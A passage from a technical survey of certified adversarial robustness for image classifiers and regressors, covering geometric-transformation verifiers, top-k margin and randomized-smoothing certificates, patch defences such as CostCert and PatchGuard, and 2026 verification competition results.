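This approach was the first to give useful certificates on full-size ImageNet images. For brightness changes of up to 40 percent, certified accuracy was 70.0 percent, while attacks reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 74.4 to 18.4 percent. Certified accuracy was 30.4 percent for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and 32.8 percent for a combination of blur, translation, brightness and contrast.

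The smoothed model used for the rotation result classified only 46.2 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 74.4 percent for the ordinary network. Each certificate has a chance of being wrong, which Li and colleagues set at 0.1 percent. Certifying an ImageNet image usually took between 200 and 2,000 seconds.

Li and colleagues also compared their smoothing method with VeriVis on whole-pixel translation. For ImageNet images shifted by up to 100 pixels, certified accuracy was 50.0 percent with smoothing and 43.2 percent with VeriVis. Enumeration certifies every safe image if it finishes, so the gap is probably because the smoothed model is more stable rather than because smoothing is a better check.

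### Faster proofs and moving cameras

Since then, the bounding methods have mainly become faster. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, built a verifier that runs on graphics processors and was 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones. It was fast enough to use during training, so networks could learn to be easy to certify. They also used it to verify a driving network.

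That speed depends on the training. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) ran the same verifier on a CIFAR-10 network without this training. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, the verifier certified at most 23 percent of images, however finely they split the range. Their own tool, Super-DeepG, certified 65 percent.

Super-DeepG keeps DeepG's straight lines but finds them with less computation. The best line below a set of sampled points always touches at least one of them, so the tool tries each point in turn and calculates the best slope directly. It can do this for all pixels in parallel. For CIFAR-10, the time per image fell from 2,390 seconds with DeepG to 7.6 seconds, and the certified share stayed at 65 percent. For handwritten digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, it took 0.4 seconds, and Cohen and colleagues certified 98 of 100 images, which was every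 image the network classified correctly.

The extra speed also allows finer splits. Super-DeepG certified 86 percent of the digits with 6-degree pieces and 98 percent with 1-degree pieces. The network was the same, so the 12-point difference came entirely from the proof method.

Larger tasks are still hard. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18 percent of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees on a network without geometric training.

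Other recent work covers more realistic scene changes. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) considers several transformations applied to several objects in an image, so one object can move while another turns. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) consider a camera that moves in three dimensions. If the camera sees a flat surface such as a road sign or a runway, one formula gives the position of every pixel after the movement. This formula replaces the rotation or shift in a method like DeepG's.

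Durand and colleagues tested 100 traffic-sign images and could not certify any of them for camera turns of up to 5 degrees or movements of up to 1 metre. The verifier ran out of time on 178 of these checks. Filling the empty edges of the turned images with reflected content instead of black made no difference. But on CIFAR-10, the same change raised the share of images certified for sideways turns of up to 2.5 degrees from 34 to 42 percent, so such tests can partly measure a network's reaction to artificial borders.

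They also tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They certified 16 percent of its test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1 percent for rotations of 1 degree. The true share of stable images may be higher, because the network was not trained for robustness and the bounds include some images that no camera movement could produce.

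## Proving that the top-k labels hold

VeriVis can list every image that a small rotation produces. An attacker who changes each pixel separately can produce too many images to list, so a proof has to use the classifier's scores or votes. The proof measures how far a top-k label leads competing labels and bounds how much of that lead an attacker can remove. Researchers have done this with the scores from a single network run, with votes over noisy copies of the image, and with votes over copies that show only part of it.

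### Leads between scores

Let f_j(x) be the score of label j on image x, and let K_ji be the Lipschitz constant of the difference f_j − f_i, the most that j's lead over i can change per unit of change in the image. If the altered image x′ is within ε of x, then

f_j(x′) − f_i(x′) ≥ f_j(x) − f_i(x) − ε · K_ji.

If the right-hand side is positive, label i cannot overtake label j on any permitted image. Leino and Fredrikson apply this check to every pair in which j is in the top k and i is not. The smallest lead that remains is the margin of the top-k set:

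m_k(x) = min [ f_j(x) − f_i(x) − ε · K_ji ], over all j in top(x, k) and all i outside it.

If m_k(x) is positive, the top-k set cannot change. An image x passes certification for relaxed top-K robustness if m(x), the largest value of m_k(x) for k from 1 to K, is positive.

Suppose no permitted change can move any score difference by more than 1. An image with scores of 5, 4.6 and 1 has a top-1 margin of 5 − 4.6 − 1 = −0.6, so the second label might overtake the first. Its top-2 margin is 4.6 − 1 − 1 = 2.6, so the top pair is safe. An image with scores of 5, 3 and 2.8 has a top-1 margin of 1 and a top-2 margin of −0.8, so the first label is safe but the pair might change. Both images pass for K = 2 because each has a positive margin for at least one k up to 2.

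The same differences can prove k-safety when the set-based criteria fail. With scores of 5, 4.2 and 3.6, neither the top-1 set nor the top-2 set is certifiable, because the gaps of 0.8 and 0.6 are both below 1. But the first label leads the third by 1.4, so the third can never come first, which proves 2-safety. Only the second label can overtake the first, so the first stays in the top two. In general, both properties hold for a given k if the first label's lead over every label outside the top k exceeds the largest possible change.

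### Abstaining, and what the certificate needs from the network

Leino and Fredrikson build the check into the classifier by adding an extra output, ⊥, meaning "no answer". Its score is the highest label score minus m(x). For label scores of 5, 4.6 and 1 and K = 2, the score of ⊥ is 5 − 2.6 = 2.4, which is below the highest label score, so the classifier answers. Under the strict criterion, K = 1, it is 5 − (−0.6) = 5.6, which is above every label score, so the classifier abstains. Because ⊥ is an output of the classifier, training can penalise abstention like any other wrong answer, which pushes the network towards larger margins.

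An attacker can make the classifier abstain at x′ even when the certificate at x guarantees that no permitted attack can change the top-k set. If a label leads by 1.2 and the permitted change is 1, an attacker may be able to cut the lead to 0.2. The ranking stays the same, but the lead is now too small for the altered image to pass the check.

The network's weights give an upper bound on each constant K_ji. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and ReLU units never increase the distance between two inputs. K_ji is therefore at most the product of the spectral norms of all layers before the last, times the length of the difference between the last layer's weight rows for j and i. If two earlier layers have norms of 1.2 and 1.5 and the row difference has length 0.8, then K_ji is at most 1.44. An input change with l2 norm 0.141 can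 then move the score difference by at most about 0.2.

For an ordinary network, this product is usually so large that the certificates are useless. Brau and colleagues point out that such a network can have a much larger lead at x than a specially trained one and still lose it over a shorter distance. A larger lead does not guarantee a larger certified radius, because multiplying all scores by ten makes both the leads and the Lipschitz constants ten times as large and leaves the radius unchanged. The network therefore needs training that keeps the constants small relative to the leads, or layers whose constants are fixed by design. Standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier.

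### Results for the margin certificate

The table gives Leino and Fredrikson's results, in percent, for an l2 radius of 0.141. The last column is certified accuracy divided by the share of images certified.

| Dataset | Criterion | Certified accuracy | Rejection rate | Accuracy without perturbation | Correct among certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | strict | 74.9 | 20.4 | 86.2 | 94 |
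| EuroSAT | groups with highway and river | 79.8 | 17.0 | 91.7 | 96 |
| EuroSAT | the same, plus a group for crops | 81.9 | 15.1 | 93.0 | 96 |
| EuroSAT | relaxed top-3 | 90.8 | 7.3 | 98.7 | 98 |
| CIFAR-100 | strict | 28.1 | 64.0 | 47.3 | 78 |
| CIFAR-100 | superclasses | 32.3 | 59.9 | 52.0 | 81 |
| CIFAR-100 | relaxed top-5 | 36.0 | 56.2 | 70.6 | 82 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | strict | 22.4 | 63.9 | 34.6 | 62 |
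| Tiny-ImageNet | relaxed top-5 | 27.7 | 44.7 | 53.7 | 50 |

The accuracy measure changes along with the criterion. Under relaxed top-3 robustness, an answer counts as correct if the true label is in the largest set of up to three labels that the method can certify. An image whose stable first label is wrong therefore still counts as a success if it also has a stable top-3 set that contains the true label. Part of the rise from 74.9 to 90.8 percent on EuroSAT comes from this looser definition of a correct answer.

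The rejection rate does not depend on true labels, so it isolates the effect on certification. On EuroSAT it fell from 20.4 percent with the strict network to 7.3 percent with the relaxed one. If the relaxed network had been correct on its certified images as often as the strict network was, its certified accuracy would have been about 87 percent. Fewer rejections account for roughly 12 of the 16 points gained.

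Tiny-ImageNet shows the opposite pattern. The relaxed network certified 55 percent of the images, compared with 36 percent for the strict network, but only half of its certified sets of up to five labels contained the true label. The strict figure comes from an earlier paper, so the two networks may differ in other ways.

Training for the relaxed criterion also helped the network meet the strict one on some images. On CIFAR-100, Leino and Fredrikson's relaxed network could certify the first label alone on 5 percent of the images that the strict network had rejected, so the easier criterion does not explain all of the improvement. Training on the superclasses helped too. The network trained this way rejected 59.9 percent of images, while the relaxed network would have rejected about 66 percent if every certified set with labels from more than one superclass had been rejected.

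### Errors in the certifier

The margin proof is valid only if the program never underestimates K_ji. Leino and Fredrikson estimate each spectral norm with power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weight matrix and measures how much it grows. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found worse problems in the published code for the method that Leino and Fredrikson extended. They trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next. This has no meaningful effect on the network's true Lipschitz constants, but the very small weights triggered a bug. The program certified 98.42 percent of the 10,000 test images as correct and robust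 at an l2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

A second bug made the program certify, at any radius, any image whose scores were all equal. An attacker with access to the network can search for such images. Both bugs occur only with unusual weights or inputs, so they are not strong evidence against the accuracies in the table. But anyone who downloads a network from a stranger and checks it with such a program could be misled.

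Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code. The replacement computes with exact fractions and uses norm bounds that are never too low, but its guarantee still assumes that the network computes exactly. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) removes this assumption by bounding how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the ball. The check still takes milliseconds per input. These programs certify the first label, but top-k margins use the same constants and could be made safe in the same way.

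### Writing k-safety for a general verifier

A general verifier can analyse a network that was not trained for certification. Most verifiers read the property from a file in VNN-LIB, a standard query language. As Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the language supports only searches for an input that meets given conditions, so the user has to negate the property by hand. The file then describes a violation, and the property holds if the verifier proves that no input matches it.

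k-safety fails if some label outside the original top k comes first, which happens when that label scores at least as high as every label in the original top k. For labels A, B, C and D, ranked in that order on the original image, the violation of 2-safety is

(y_C ≥ y_A and y_C ≥ y_B) or (y_D ≥ y_A and y_D ≥ y_B),

where y is the score on the altered image. The user runs the network once on the original image to find its top k, and the query then refers only to the altered image. Because the comparisons use "≥", a tie for first place counts as a violation.

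Replacing each "and" with "or" turns this into the query for top-2 set robustness, which fails if any outside label's score reaches that of any inside label. For 1,000 labels and k = 5, the k-safety query has 995 alternatives with five comparisons each, while the set query has 4,975 alternatives with one comparison each. Label retention is much harder to write out, because a violation requires the scores of some group of k other labels to reach that of the retained label. With 1,000 labels there are about 8 trillion groups of five, so a practical encoding has to count the labels whose scores reach it. Relaxed top-K robustness takes up to K separate set queries, and proving any one of them is enough.

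A user can also compress the k-safety check into a single number by adding a few units to the end of the network:

max(y_A, y_B) − max(y_C, y_D).

The image is 2-safe if this value is positive on every altered image. ReLU units can compute the maximum exactly, since max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a), so a verifier for ReLU networks can handle the extended network.

A verifier that bounds each score difference separately can fail to prove k-safety even when it holds. Suppose a parameter c runs from −1 to 1 and the scores are A = c + 0.1, B = −c and C = −0.5. Label C beats A at c = −1 and beats B at c = 1, so neither A nor B stays ahead of C over the whole range. Yet C never comes first, because A or B is always ahead of it. Splitting the range at zero solves the problem, because B beats C when c ≤ 0 and A beats C when c ≥ 0.

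The first version of VNN-LIB did not exactly define its grammar or meaning, and different tools accepted incompatible variants. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines both exactly and lets one query refer to several copies of a network. Local k-safety needs only one copy, but a global version, in which the original image also varies, needs two.

Complete verification is general, but it can take exponential time. For the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, Leino and Fredrikson certified their grouped version of the one-step rule with a single network run per input, while earlier formal methods had needed hours even on smaller networks. But they had to train a new network, which abstained on 19.5 percent of inputs at a radius of only 0.01.

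### Votes over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can be applied without knowing the network's weights, because it uses only the base classifier's votes on noisy copies of the image. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. The certificate applies to the resulting smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier, which may remain fragile.

The method works because two images that are close together have noisy copies that are hard to tell apart. If a label has a share p of the votes at x, then at any image at distance R its share is at least

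Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A label with 84 percent of the votes, for example, keeps at least about 50 percent after a change of size σ. These limits hold for any base classifier and also for the combined share of several labels.

Jia and colleagues use both limits to find how far an attacker must go to push a chosen label l out of the top k. Let p_l be a lower bound on its share. Take its k strongest rivals, and let s_t be an upper bound on the combined share of the weakest t of them. Label l stays in the top k for every change smaller than R, where R solves

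Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − R/σ) = min [ Φ(Φ⁻¹(s_t) + R/σ) / t ], over t = 1, …, k.

The left side is the smallest share that l can have after the attack. To push l out of the top k, k other labels must each reach at least that share, so the weakest t of them must together reach at least t times that share. If they cannot do so for some t, the attack fails. Each t gives a radius, and the largest is the certified radius.

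Suppose σ = 0.5, label l has 40 percent of the votes, and its strongest rivals have 30 and 20 percent. For k = 1 only the 30 percent rival matters, and the radius is about 0.068. For k = 2 both rivals would have to overtake l. Comparing l with the weaker one (t = 1) gives a radius of about 0.147, and comparing it with both together (t = 2) gives about 0.132. The certified radius is the larger of the two, 0.147.

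The sum matters more when the rivals are close to each other. If they have 26 and 24 percent, the weaker rival alone gives a radius of 0.113, while the pair still gives 0.132. Each noisy copy provides only one vote, so a vote that raises one rival cannot also raise the other. Bounding the two rivals separately leaves out this constraint and overstates what the attacker can do.

The same example shows how label retention differs from k-safety. If l is the original first label, the comparison with the weaker rival also proves 2-safety, but only up to 0.113, because l stays ahead of every label outside the top two. Between 0.113 and 0.132, the theorem guarantees that l stays in the top two but does not rule out the third label coming first. For k-safety, one can therefore use the cost-sensitive formula of Xin and colleagues and treat every label outside the top k as harmful.

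Jia and colleagues also prove that, with Gaussian noise, these bounds on the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, provided the bounds are compatible with shares that add up to one. Beyond that radius, the label would drop out of the top k for some base classifier that satisfies the same bounds. A larger radius therefore requires tighter bounds on the votes, a base classifier that is steadier under noise, or more information about that classifier.

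### Estimating the votes

Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so Jia and colleagues estimate them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are confidence intervals for a proportion that hold at any sample size. They divide the permitted error of 0.1 percent among the labels because all the bounds have to be right at once. With 1,000 labels, each interval is allowed a one-in-a-million chance of failing. They find R by repeatedly halving a search range, because the equation has no closed-form solution when t is above 1.

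A simpler option is to bound only the share of l and let its rivals have everything else between them. The radius then has a closed form:

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_l) + Φ⁻¹(k/(k + 1))).

This is positive whenever l has more than 1/(k + 1) of the votes, because k rivals cannot all match a label with more than that share. With σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires 84 percent of the votes for k = 1, 63 percent for k = 3 and 51 percent for k = 5. Jia and colleagues found that this version gives better results at large radii, while separate intervals for each rival do better at small ones.

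Displaying the list of labels requires a separate test. The prediction algorithm of Jia and colleagues abstains unless each of the first k labels has significantly more votes than the next. This is stricter than necessary when only the set of labels matters, not their order. If two labels have 40,000 and 39,950 votes and all the others have far fewer, the top-2 set is clear, but the algorithm abstains because the difference between the first two is not significant.

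At an l2 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 46.6% | not given | 57.8% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 58.8% | 67.2% | not given |

On ImageNet, the accuracy gaps between values of k were about as large at this radius as without an attack. Much of the 16-point gain from k = 1 to k = 5 therefore comes simply from having five guesses. On CIFAR-10, the gaps were smaller under attack than without one, and they shrank further as the radius grew. Less noise gives higher accuracy on unaltered images but makes certified accuracy fall faster as the radius grows.

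### Making smoothing cheaper

Certifying one image with 100,000 network runs would take about ten minutes at the 5.9 milliseconds per run that Pei and colleagues measured for VGG-19 in batches. Using fewer copies takes less time but gives a smaller certified radius. If the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label and σ is 0.5, the simple formula certifies a radius of about 1.9 for k = 1. With 1,000 copies, again all given the same label, the radius is about 1.2, which is nearly two thirds as large for a hundredth of the runs. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses this relation between sample size and radius and applies it to models that process both images and text.

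The base classifier must also work on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply when the base classifier was not trained on them. One solution is to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does this with diffusion models, image generators that work by removing noise, and describes them as highly effective even off the shelf.

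Lin and colleagues avoid most of the network runs. They approximate the network near x by a linear function, calculate how noise would spread its scores, and draw samples from the calculated distribution. On small devices such as the Raspberry Pi, this was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing. The confidence interval covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution, so the certificate also assumes that the linear approximation is good. The method certifies only the first label. Its approximate vote shares could be put into the top-k equation, but the result would depend on the same assumption.

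Noise with a small l2 radius is also the wrong defence against an attacker who changes a few pixels completely. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) certifies top-k predictions when the attacker may change a limited number of pixels by any amount. Zhou and colleagues note that this method can defend against changes to at most five pixels, which is far fewer than a sticker covers.

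### Votes over partly hidden copies

A sticker or printed patch can change thousands of pixels, but they all lie in one place. Defences against patches use this by classifying many copies of the image, each showing only a small part of it. A patch can affect only the copies in which some of it is visible.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, each copy of the image shows a vertical strip 19 pixels wide and hides the rest. An image 224 pixels wide gives 224 copies, one for each position of the strip. A vision transformer classifies each copy, and each result counts as one vote. A patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + 18 strips, so an attacker can change at most 50 votes with a 32-pixel patch and 114 with a 96-pixel one.

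The tool CostCert calculates how many votes an attacker would need to push the true label out of the top k. In one example, a photograph of a panda has 17 copies. Nine vote for "panda", four for "dog" and four for "cat". A patch can touch three copies, and in the worst position all three had voted for "panda". Removing those three votes leaves six for "panda", four for "dog" and four for "cat", which the attacker cannot change.

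PatchGuard, the earlier method, compares labels in pairs. "Dog" could receive all three controlled votes and reach 7, which is more than the 6 for "panda". "Cat" could also reach 7. PatchGuard therefore counts both labels as able to overtake "panda" and certifies only that "panda" stays in the top three, which is trivial with three labels.

But the attacker has only three votes in total, while PatchGuard's two comparisons together allow for six. To push "panda" into third place, the attacker must raise both rivals to at least 6 votes, counting ties against "panda". That takes two extra votes for "dog" and two for "cat". The attacker has three votes, not four, so "panda" stays in the top two. It is not certified for k = 1, because two extra votes are enough for one rival to tie with it.

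If the true label l has the most clean votes, the cost of pushing it out of the top k is

k · v_l − (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_k),

where v_l is its number of clean votes and v₁ to v_k are those of its k strongest rivals. In the example this is 2 · 6 − (4 + 4) = 4. If n − 1 rivals already match or exceed l in clean votes, the attacker only needs to raise k − n + 1 more, and the formula counts only those. CostCert repeats the calculation for every possible position of the patch and certifies the image if the cost always exceeds the budget. It thus avoids trying every division of the votes among the labels. The reasoning resembles the sum in the theorem of Jia and colleagues, since in both cases one vote cannot help two rivals.

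PatchGuard's overestimate of the attacker's budget grows with the number of labels. With 1,000 labels, its comparisons together allow the attacker up to 999 times the real budget. This does no harm when k = 1, because the attacker needs only one rival label to succeed and can give it every vote.

k-safety also depends on whether a single rival can come first, so comparing labels in pairs does not inflate the budget. Suppose the clean votes in the panda example were 6, 4 and 3, with "dog" originally second. Pushing "panda" to third place would cost five votes, so CostCert would certify that it stays in the top two. But three votes would bring "cat" level with "panda" for first place, so 2-safety would remain unproved.

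### CostCert and PatchGuard on ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues ran both methods with the same vision transformer. The table gives their ImageNet results for a 32-pixel patch, which covers about 2 percent of the image. PatchGuard normally discards a group of suspicious votes before counting, a step called masking. The last column shows its results without masking.

| k | CostCert | PatchGuard | PatchGuard without masking |
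|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0% | 43.5% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 52.5% | 47.2% |
| 3 | 59.4% | 57.1% | 49.8% |
| 4 | 63.6% | 60.0% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 62.2% | 52.1% |

CostCert and PatchGuard without masking use the same classifier, so the 14-point difference at k = 5 comes entirely from the proof method. At k = 1 they certify the same share of images. Masking lets PatchGuard certify a larger share than CostCert at k = 1, but it also discards useful votes. At k = 5, PatchGuard with masking labels 85.1 percent of unpatched images correctly, compared with 87.7 percent for CostCert.

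The difference grows with patch size. For one photograph of a marmot, PatchGuard certified the label for k = 7 and CostCert for k = 4 when the patch was 48 pixels. At 80 pixels, CostCert certified it for k = 11, but PatchGuard only for k = 1,000, which guarantees nothing because ImageNet has only 1,000 labels. PatchGuard's median k on ImageNet was also 1,000 at 80 pixels, and at 96 pixels k was 1,000 for every image.

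Pairwise comparison can fail even when the vote is unanimous. On 2,365 ImageNet images, all 224 strips vote for the true label. A 96-pixel patch controls up to 114 of these votes, which leaves the true label with 110. Any other label could receive all 114, so comparing the true label with one rival at a time cannot rule out any of the other 999. CostCert takes into account that rivals must share the 114 votes. Raising two of them to 110 would take 220, so it certifies all these images for k = 2. With k = 5 or 10, it certified between 29.9 and 57.3 percent of images at this patch size across ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and a set of traffic signs.

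These results assume one square patch whose size the defender knows. Two patches could control up to twice as many votes, and a wider patch could also control more.

### Comparing cost, certainty and coverage

| Method | Network runs per image | Certainty | What it proves directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score margins | 1 | proof, if the Lipschitz bounds are sound | relaxed top-K or affinity robustness |
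| General verifier | no useful limit in the worst case | proof, if the program is correct | any of the five criteria that the user can encode |
| Noisy copies | 100,000 | at most 0.1% chance of error per image | retention of a chosen label |
| Partly hidden copies | 224 | proof for one patch of known size | retention of the true label |

Running the network takes most of the time in the last two methods. After collecting the votes, CostCert analysed the whole ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images in 1,048 seconds, or about 0.02 seconds per image. The same network runs can often also be used to prove top-k set robustness or k-safety.

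The 0.1 percent error allowance in smoothing applies to each image separately, so 1,000 certified images should include at most about one with an invalid certificate. Many more images have no certificate at all, but an attacker who can submit many images may look for those with invalid certificates.

Rounding is easier to handle with partly hidden copies than with a margin certificate, which needs the additional bound that Murray derived. A strip that misses the patch is identical in the original and patched images, so the deployed network gives it the same label however it rounds, as long as repeated runs give identical results.

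The methods cannot be ranked by their certified accuracies, because they cover different attacks. Changing every colour value under a 32-pixel patch by 0.5 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 28, more than 50 times the radius of 0.5 that Jia and colleagues certified. Conversely, CostCert's proof does not cover an attacker who changes every pixel slightly, since such a change affects every strip and leaves no clean votes.

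Newer work has extended single-label certificates more than top-k certificates. CostCert (2025) and *RobustMask* (2025) both go beyond a single label, and *RobustMask* certifies document rankings by randomly masking words. Unlike CostCert, *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify answers for images that may already contain a patch when a deployed system receives them, but it covers only the top-ranked label.

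## Proving that a regressor stays within tolerance

Proving t-safety requires bounds on only one number, the regressor's output, whereas a proof for a classifier has to show that some labels score higher than others. For small and medium-sized networks, a verifier can calculate a range that contains every output the allowed perturbations can produce, then check that the range lies within t of f(x). For larger networks, researchers usually replace the model with the average or median of its outputs on noisy copies of the input, and prove that this replacement stays within the tolerance.

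### Calculating an output range

Consider a steering network with one input c, a brightness change between −1 and 1. It has two ReLU units and an output y in degrees:

h₁ = max(0, c + 1), h₂ = max(0, c), y = h₁ − h₂.

On the original frame c is 0, so y is 1. Interval arithmetic passes the whole range of c through the network one step at a time. Since c lies in [−1, 1], h₁ lies in [0, 2] and h₂ in [0, 1], so y lies in [−1, 2]. The lower end is 2 degrees from the original output, so if t is 1.5, the verifier has to return "unknown".

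The network is t-safe. When c is negative, h₂ is 0 and y = c + 1, which lies between 0 and 1. When c is positive, y = (c + 1) − c = 1. The output therefore never moves by more than 1 degree. As in the example of 2x − x, interval arithmetic does not find this bound because it treats the two terms as independent.

Splitting the range at c = 0 solves the problem. The darker half gives [0, 1] and the brighter half gives [0, 2], so no output is more than 1 degree from the original.

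A verifier can also keep track of how each unit depends on c. Between −1 and 1, h₂ lies below the line (c + 1)/2 and above the line a · c, for any slope a from 0 to 1. Since h₁ equals c + 1 throughout,

(c + 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ 1 + (1 − a) · c.

Setting a = 0 gives an output range of [0, 2], while a = 1 gives the exact range, [0, 1]. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem according to whether a ReLU unit is on or off.

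An exact solver gives each undecided unit a switch b that is either 0 or 1. For h₂ the constraints are

0 ≤ h₂ ≤ b and c ≤ h₂ ≤ c + 1 − b.

Setting b = 0 forces h₂ to be 0, and b = 1 forces it to equal c. The solver then finds the true minimum and maximum of y. The unit h₁ needs no switch because its input is never negative. Each extra switch can double the number of cases, so the number of undecided units often matters more than the network's size. The competition's ReLUSplitter benchmark contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

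To express t-safety for a general verifier, the user only needs to run the network once to get f(x) and specify the violation as y ≥ f(x) + t or y ≤ f(x) − t. The smallest t that the verifier can prove is the distance from f(x) to the farther end of the output range.

### Regressors in the 2026 competition

The competition included five benchmarks that test numerical predictions. The table, based on results from Ladner and colleagues, shows how many queries four of the leading tools settled by proof or counterexample.

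| Benchmark | What the network predicts | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL | remaining life of an aircraft component | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| LinearizeNN | control of a taxiing aircraft | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| cGAN | distance to a car in a generated image | 21 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 16 |
| ml4acopf | settings for a power grid | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 |
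| NN4Sys | database lookups and video bitrates | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 |

Some of these properties are close to t-safety. The Collins RUL robustness queries change 2 to 16 sensor values by 5 to 40 percent and limit the effect on the predicted lifetime. LinearizeNN requires the output to stay within a margin of a linear function of the input, which resembles the corrected criterion for cases where the right answer changes with the input. The power-grid queries check whether the predicted settings break physical or operating limits by more than a tolerance.

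In LinearizeNN and cGAN, a generator produces the image from four or five numbers, so the verifier searches only a four- or five-dimensional space. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but a real camera frame may not be among them. The high scores on these two benchmarks therefore don't show that verifiers can handle a driving network under pixel attacks. When every pixel of a small photograph could vary, α,β-CROWN settled 80 percent of the queries for CIFAR-100 classifiers and 61.5 percent for vision transformers.

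SuperSimple, an intentionally basic entry, uses linear bounds with optimised slopes but no splitting. It settled 15 of the 60 LinearizeNN queries, 17 of the 69 power-grid queries and 26 of the 194 NN4Sys queries. α,β-CROWN starts from the same kind of bounds, so most of its advantage over SuperSimple probably comes from splitting and related refinements.

SobolBox samples outputs instead of bounding them, and reports a property as proved if its search finds no violation. It answered all 60 LinearizeNN queries correctly. On cGAN, it gave 19 correct answers and two wrong ones, which left it with a negative total. It also found two fewer counterexamples than the best tools, so it probably reported two unsafe cases as safe.

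Vibecheck came second overall and received no penalties for wrong answers. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

### The average and the median of noisy outputs

Randomized smoothing is still possible when the network is too large for a verifier or its weights are secret. As with classifiers, the certificate covers only the smoothed model g, not the base model f.

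To compare the certificates, suppose a steering model receives many noisy copies of a frame, with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5 per pixel value. Its outputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and it cannot steer more than 25 degrees either way. The tolerance t is 5 degrees, and the attacker's perturbation has an l2 norm of at most R.

For bounded outputs, one can certify the average with the same limits that apply to a classifier's vote shares. Those limits come from the theory that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed for classifiers. Rescale the outputs so that −25 becomes 0 and 25 becomes 1, and let m be their average. After the attack, the rescaled average is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + R/σ), with a matching lower limit. Here m is 0.5 and the tolerance of 5 degrees is 0.1 on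 the new scale, so the certified radius is

0.5 · Φ⁻¹(0.6) ≈ 0.127.

This bound is conservative because it doesn't account for how the outputs are spread. It would be the same if half of them were −25 degrees and half were 25. Without a limit on the outputs, this method gives no certificate, because a single output of 10,000 degrees among 1,000 copies would shift the average by 10 degrees.

The median is much less sensitive to extreme values. Chiang, Curry and colleagues used it to certify object detectors in *Detection as Regression* (2020). Under a perturbation of size R, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original noisy outputs:

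Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ).

To see why, let q be the upper percentile. On the original frame, a share Φ(R/σ) of the noisy outputs is at or below q. The attack can reduce this share to Φ(R/σ − R/σ) = Φ(0) = 1/2, but no further. At least half of the outputs are still at or below q, so the median cannot exceed q. The lower limit follows in the same way.

If the perturbation is half the noise level, the limits are about the 31st and 69th percentiles, which are −2.5 and 2.5 degrees in the example. At R = 0.5, the limits are the 16th and 84th percentiles, which are −5 and 5 degrees, so the certified radius is 0.5.

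The percentiles have to be estimated from a finite sample, so the certificate needs a safety margin. With 1,000 noisy copies and an error allowance of 0.1 percent, the upper limit at R = 0.25 would be roughly the 738th smallest output instead of the 692nd.

The average and the median can both go wrong when two different answers are reasonable. Suppose 55 percent of the noisy copies steer 10 degrees right around an obstacle and 45 percent steer 10 degrees left. The average is 1 degree right, straight at the obstacle. The median is 10 degrees right, which is sensible, but a small attack could flip it to 10 degrees left.

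### Requiring most outputs to be acceptable

RS-Reg, the method of Miri Rekavandi and colleagues, starts with a range of outputs that the user would accept. Let p be the share of noisy outputs in that range on the original input, and P the share that the user requires under attack. A single run of the base model on a noisy copy meets the requirement for every perturbation up to

r = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

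In the steering example, only 68 percent of the outputs are within 5 degrees of zero, so RS-Reg cannot certify P = 80 percent at any radius. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, the share rises to 95 percent and the radius is about 0.42.

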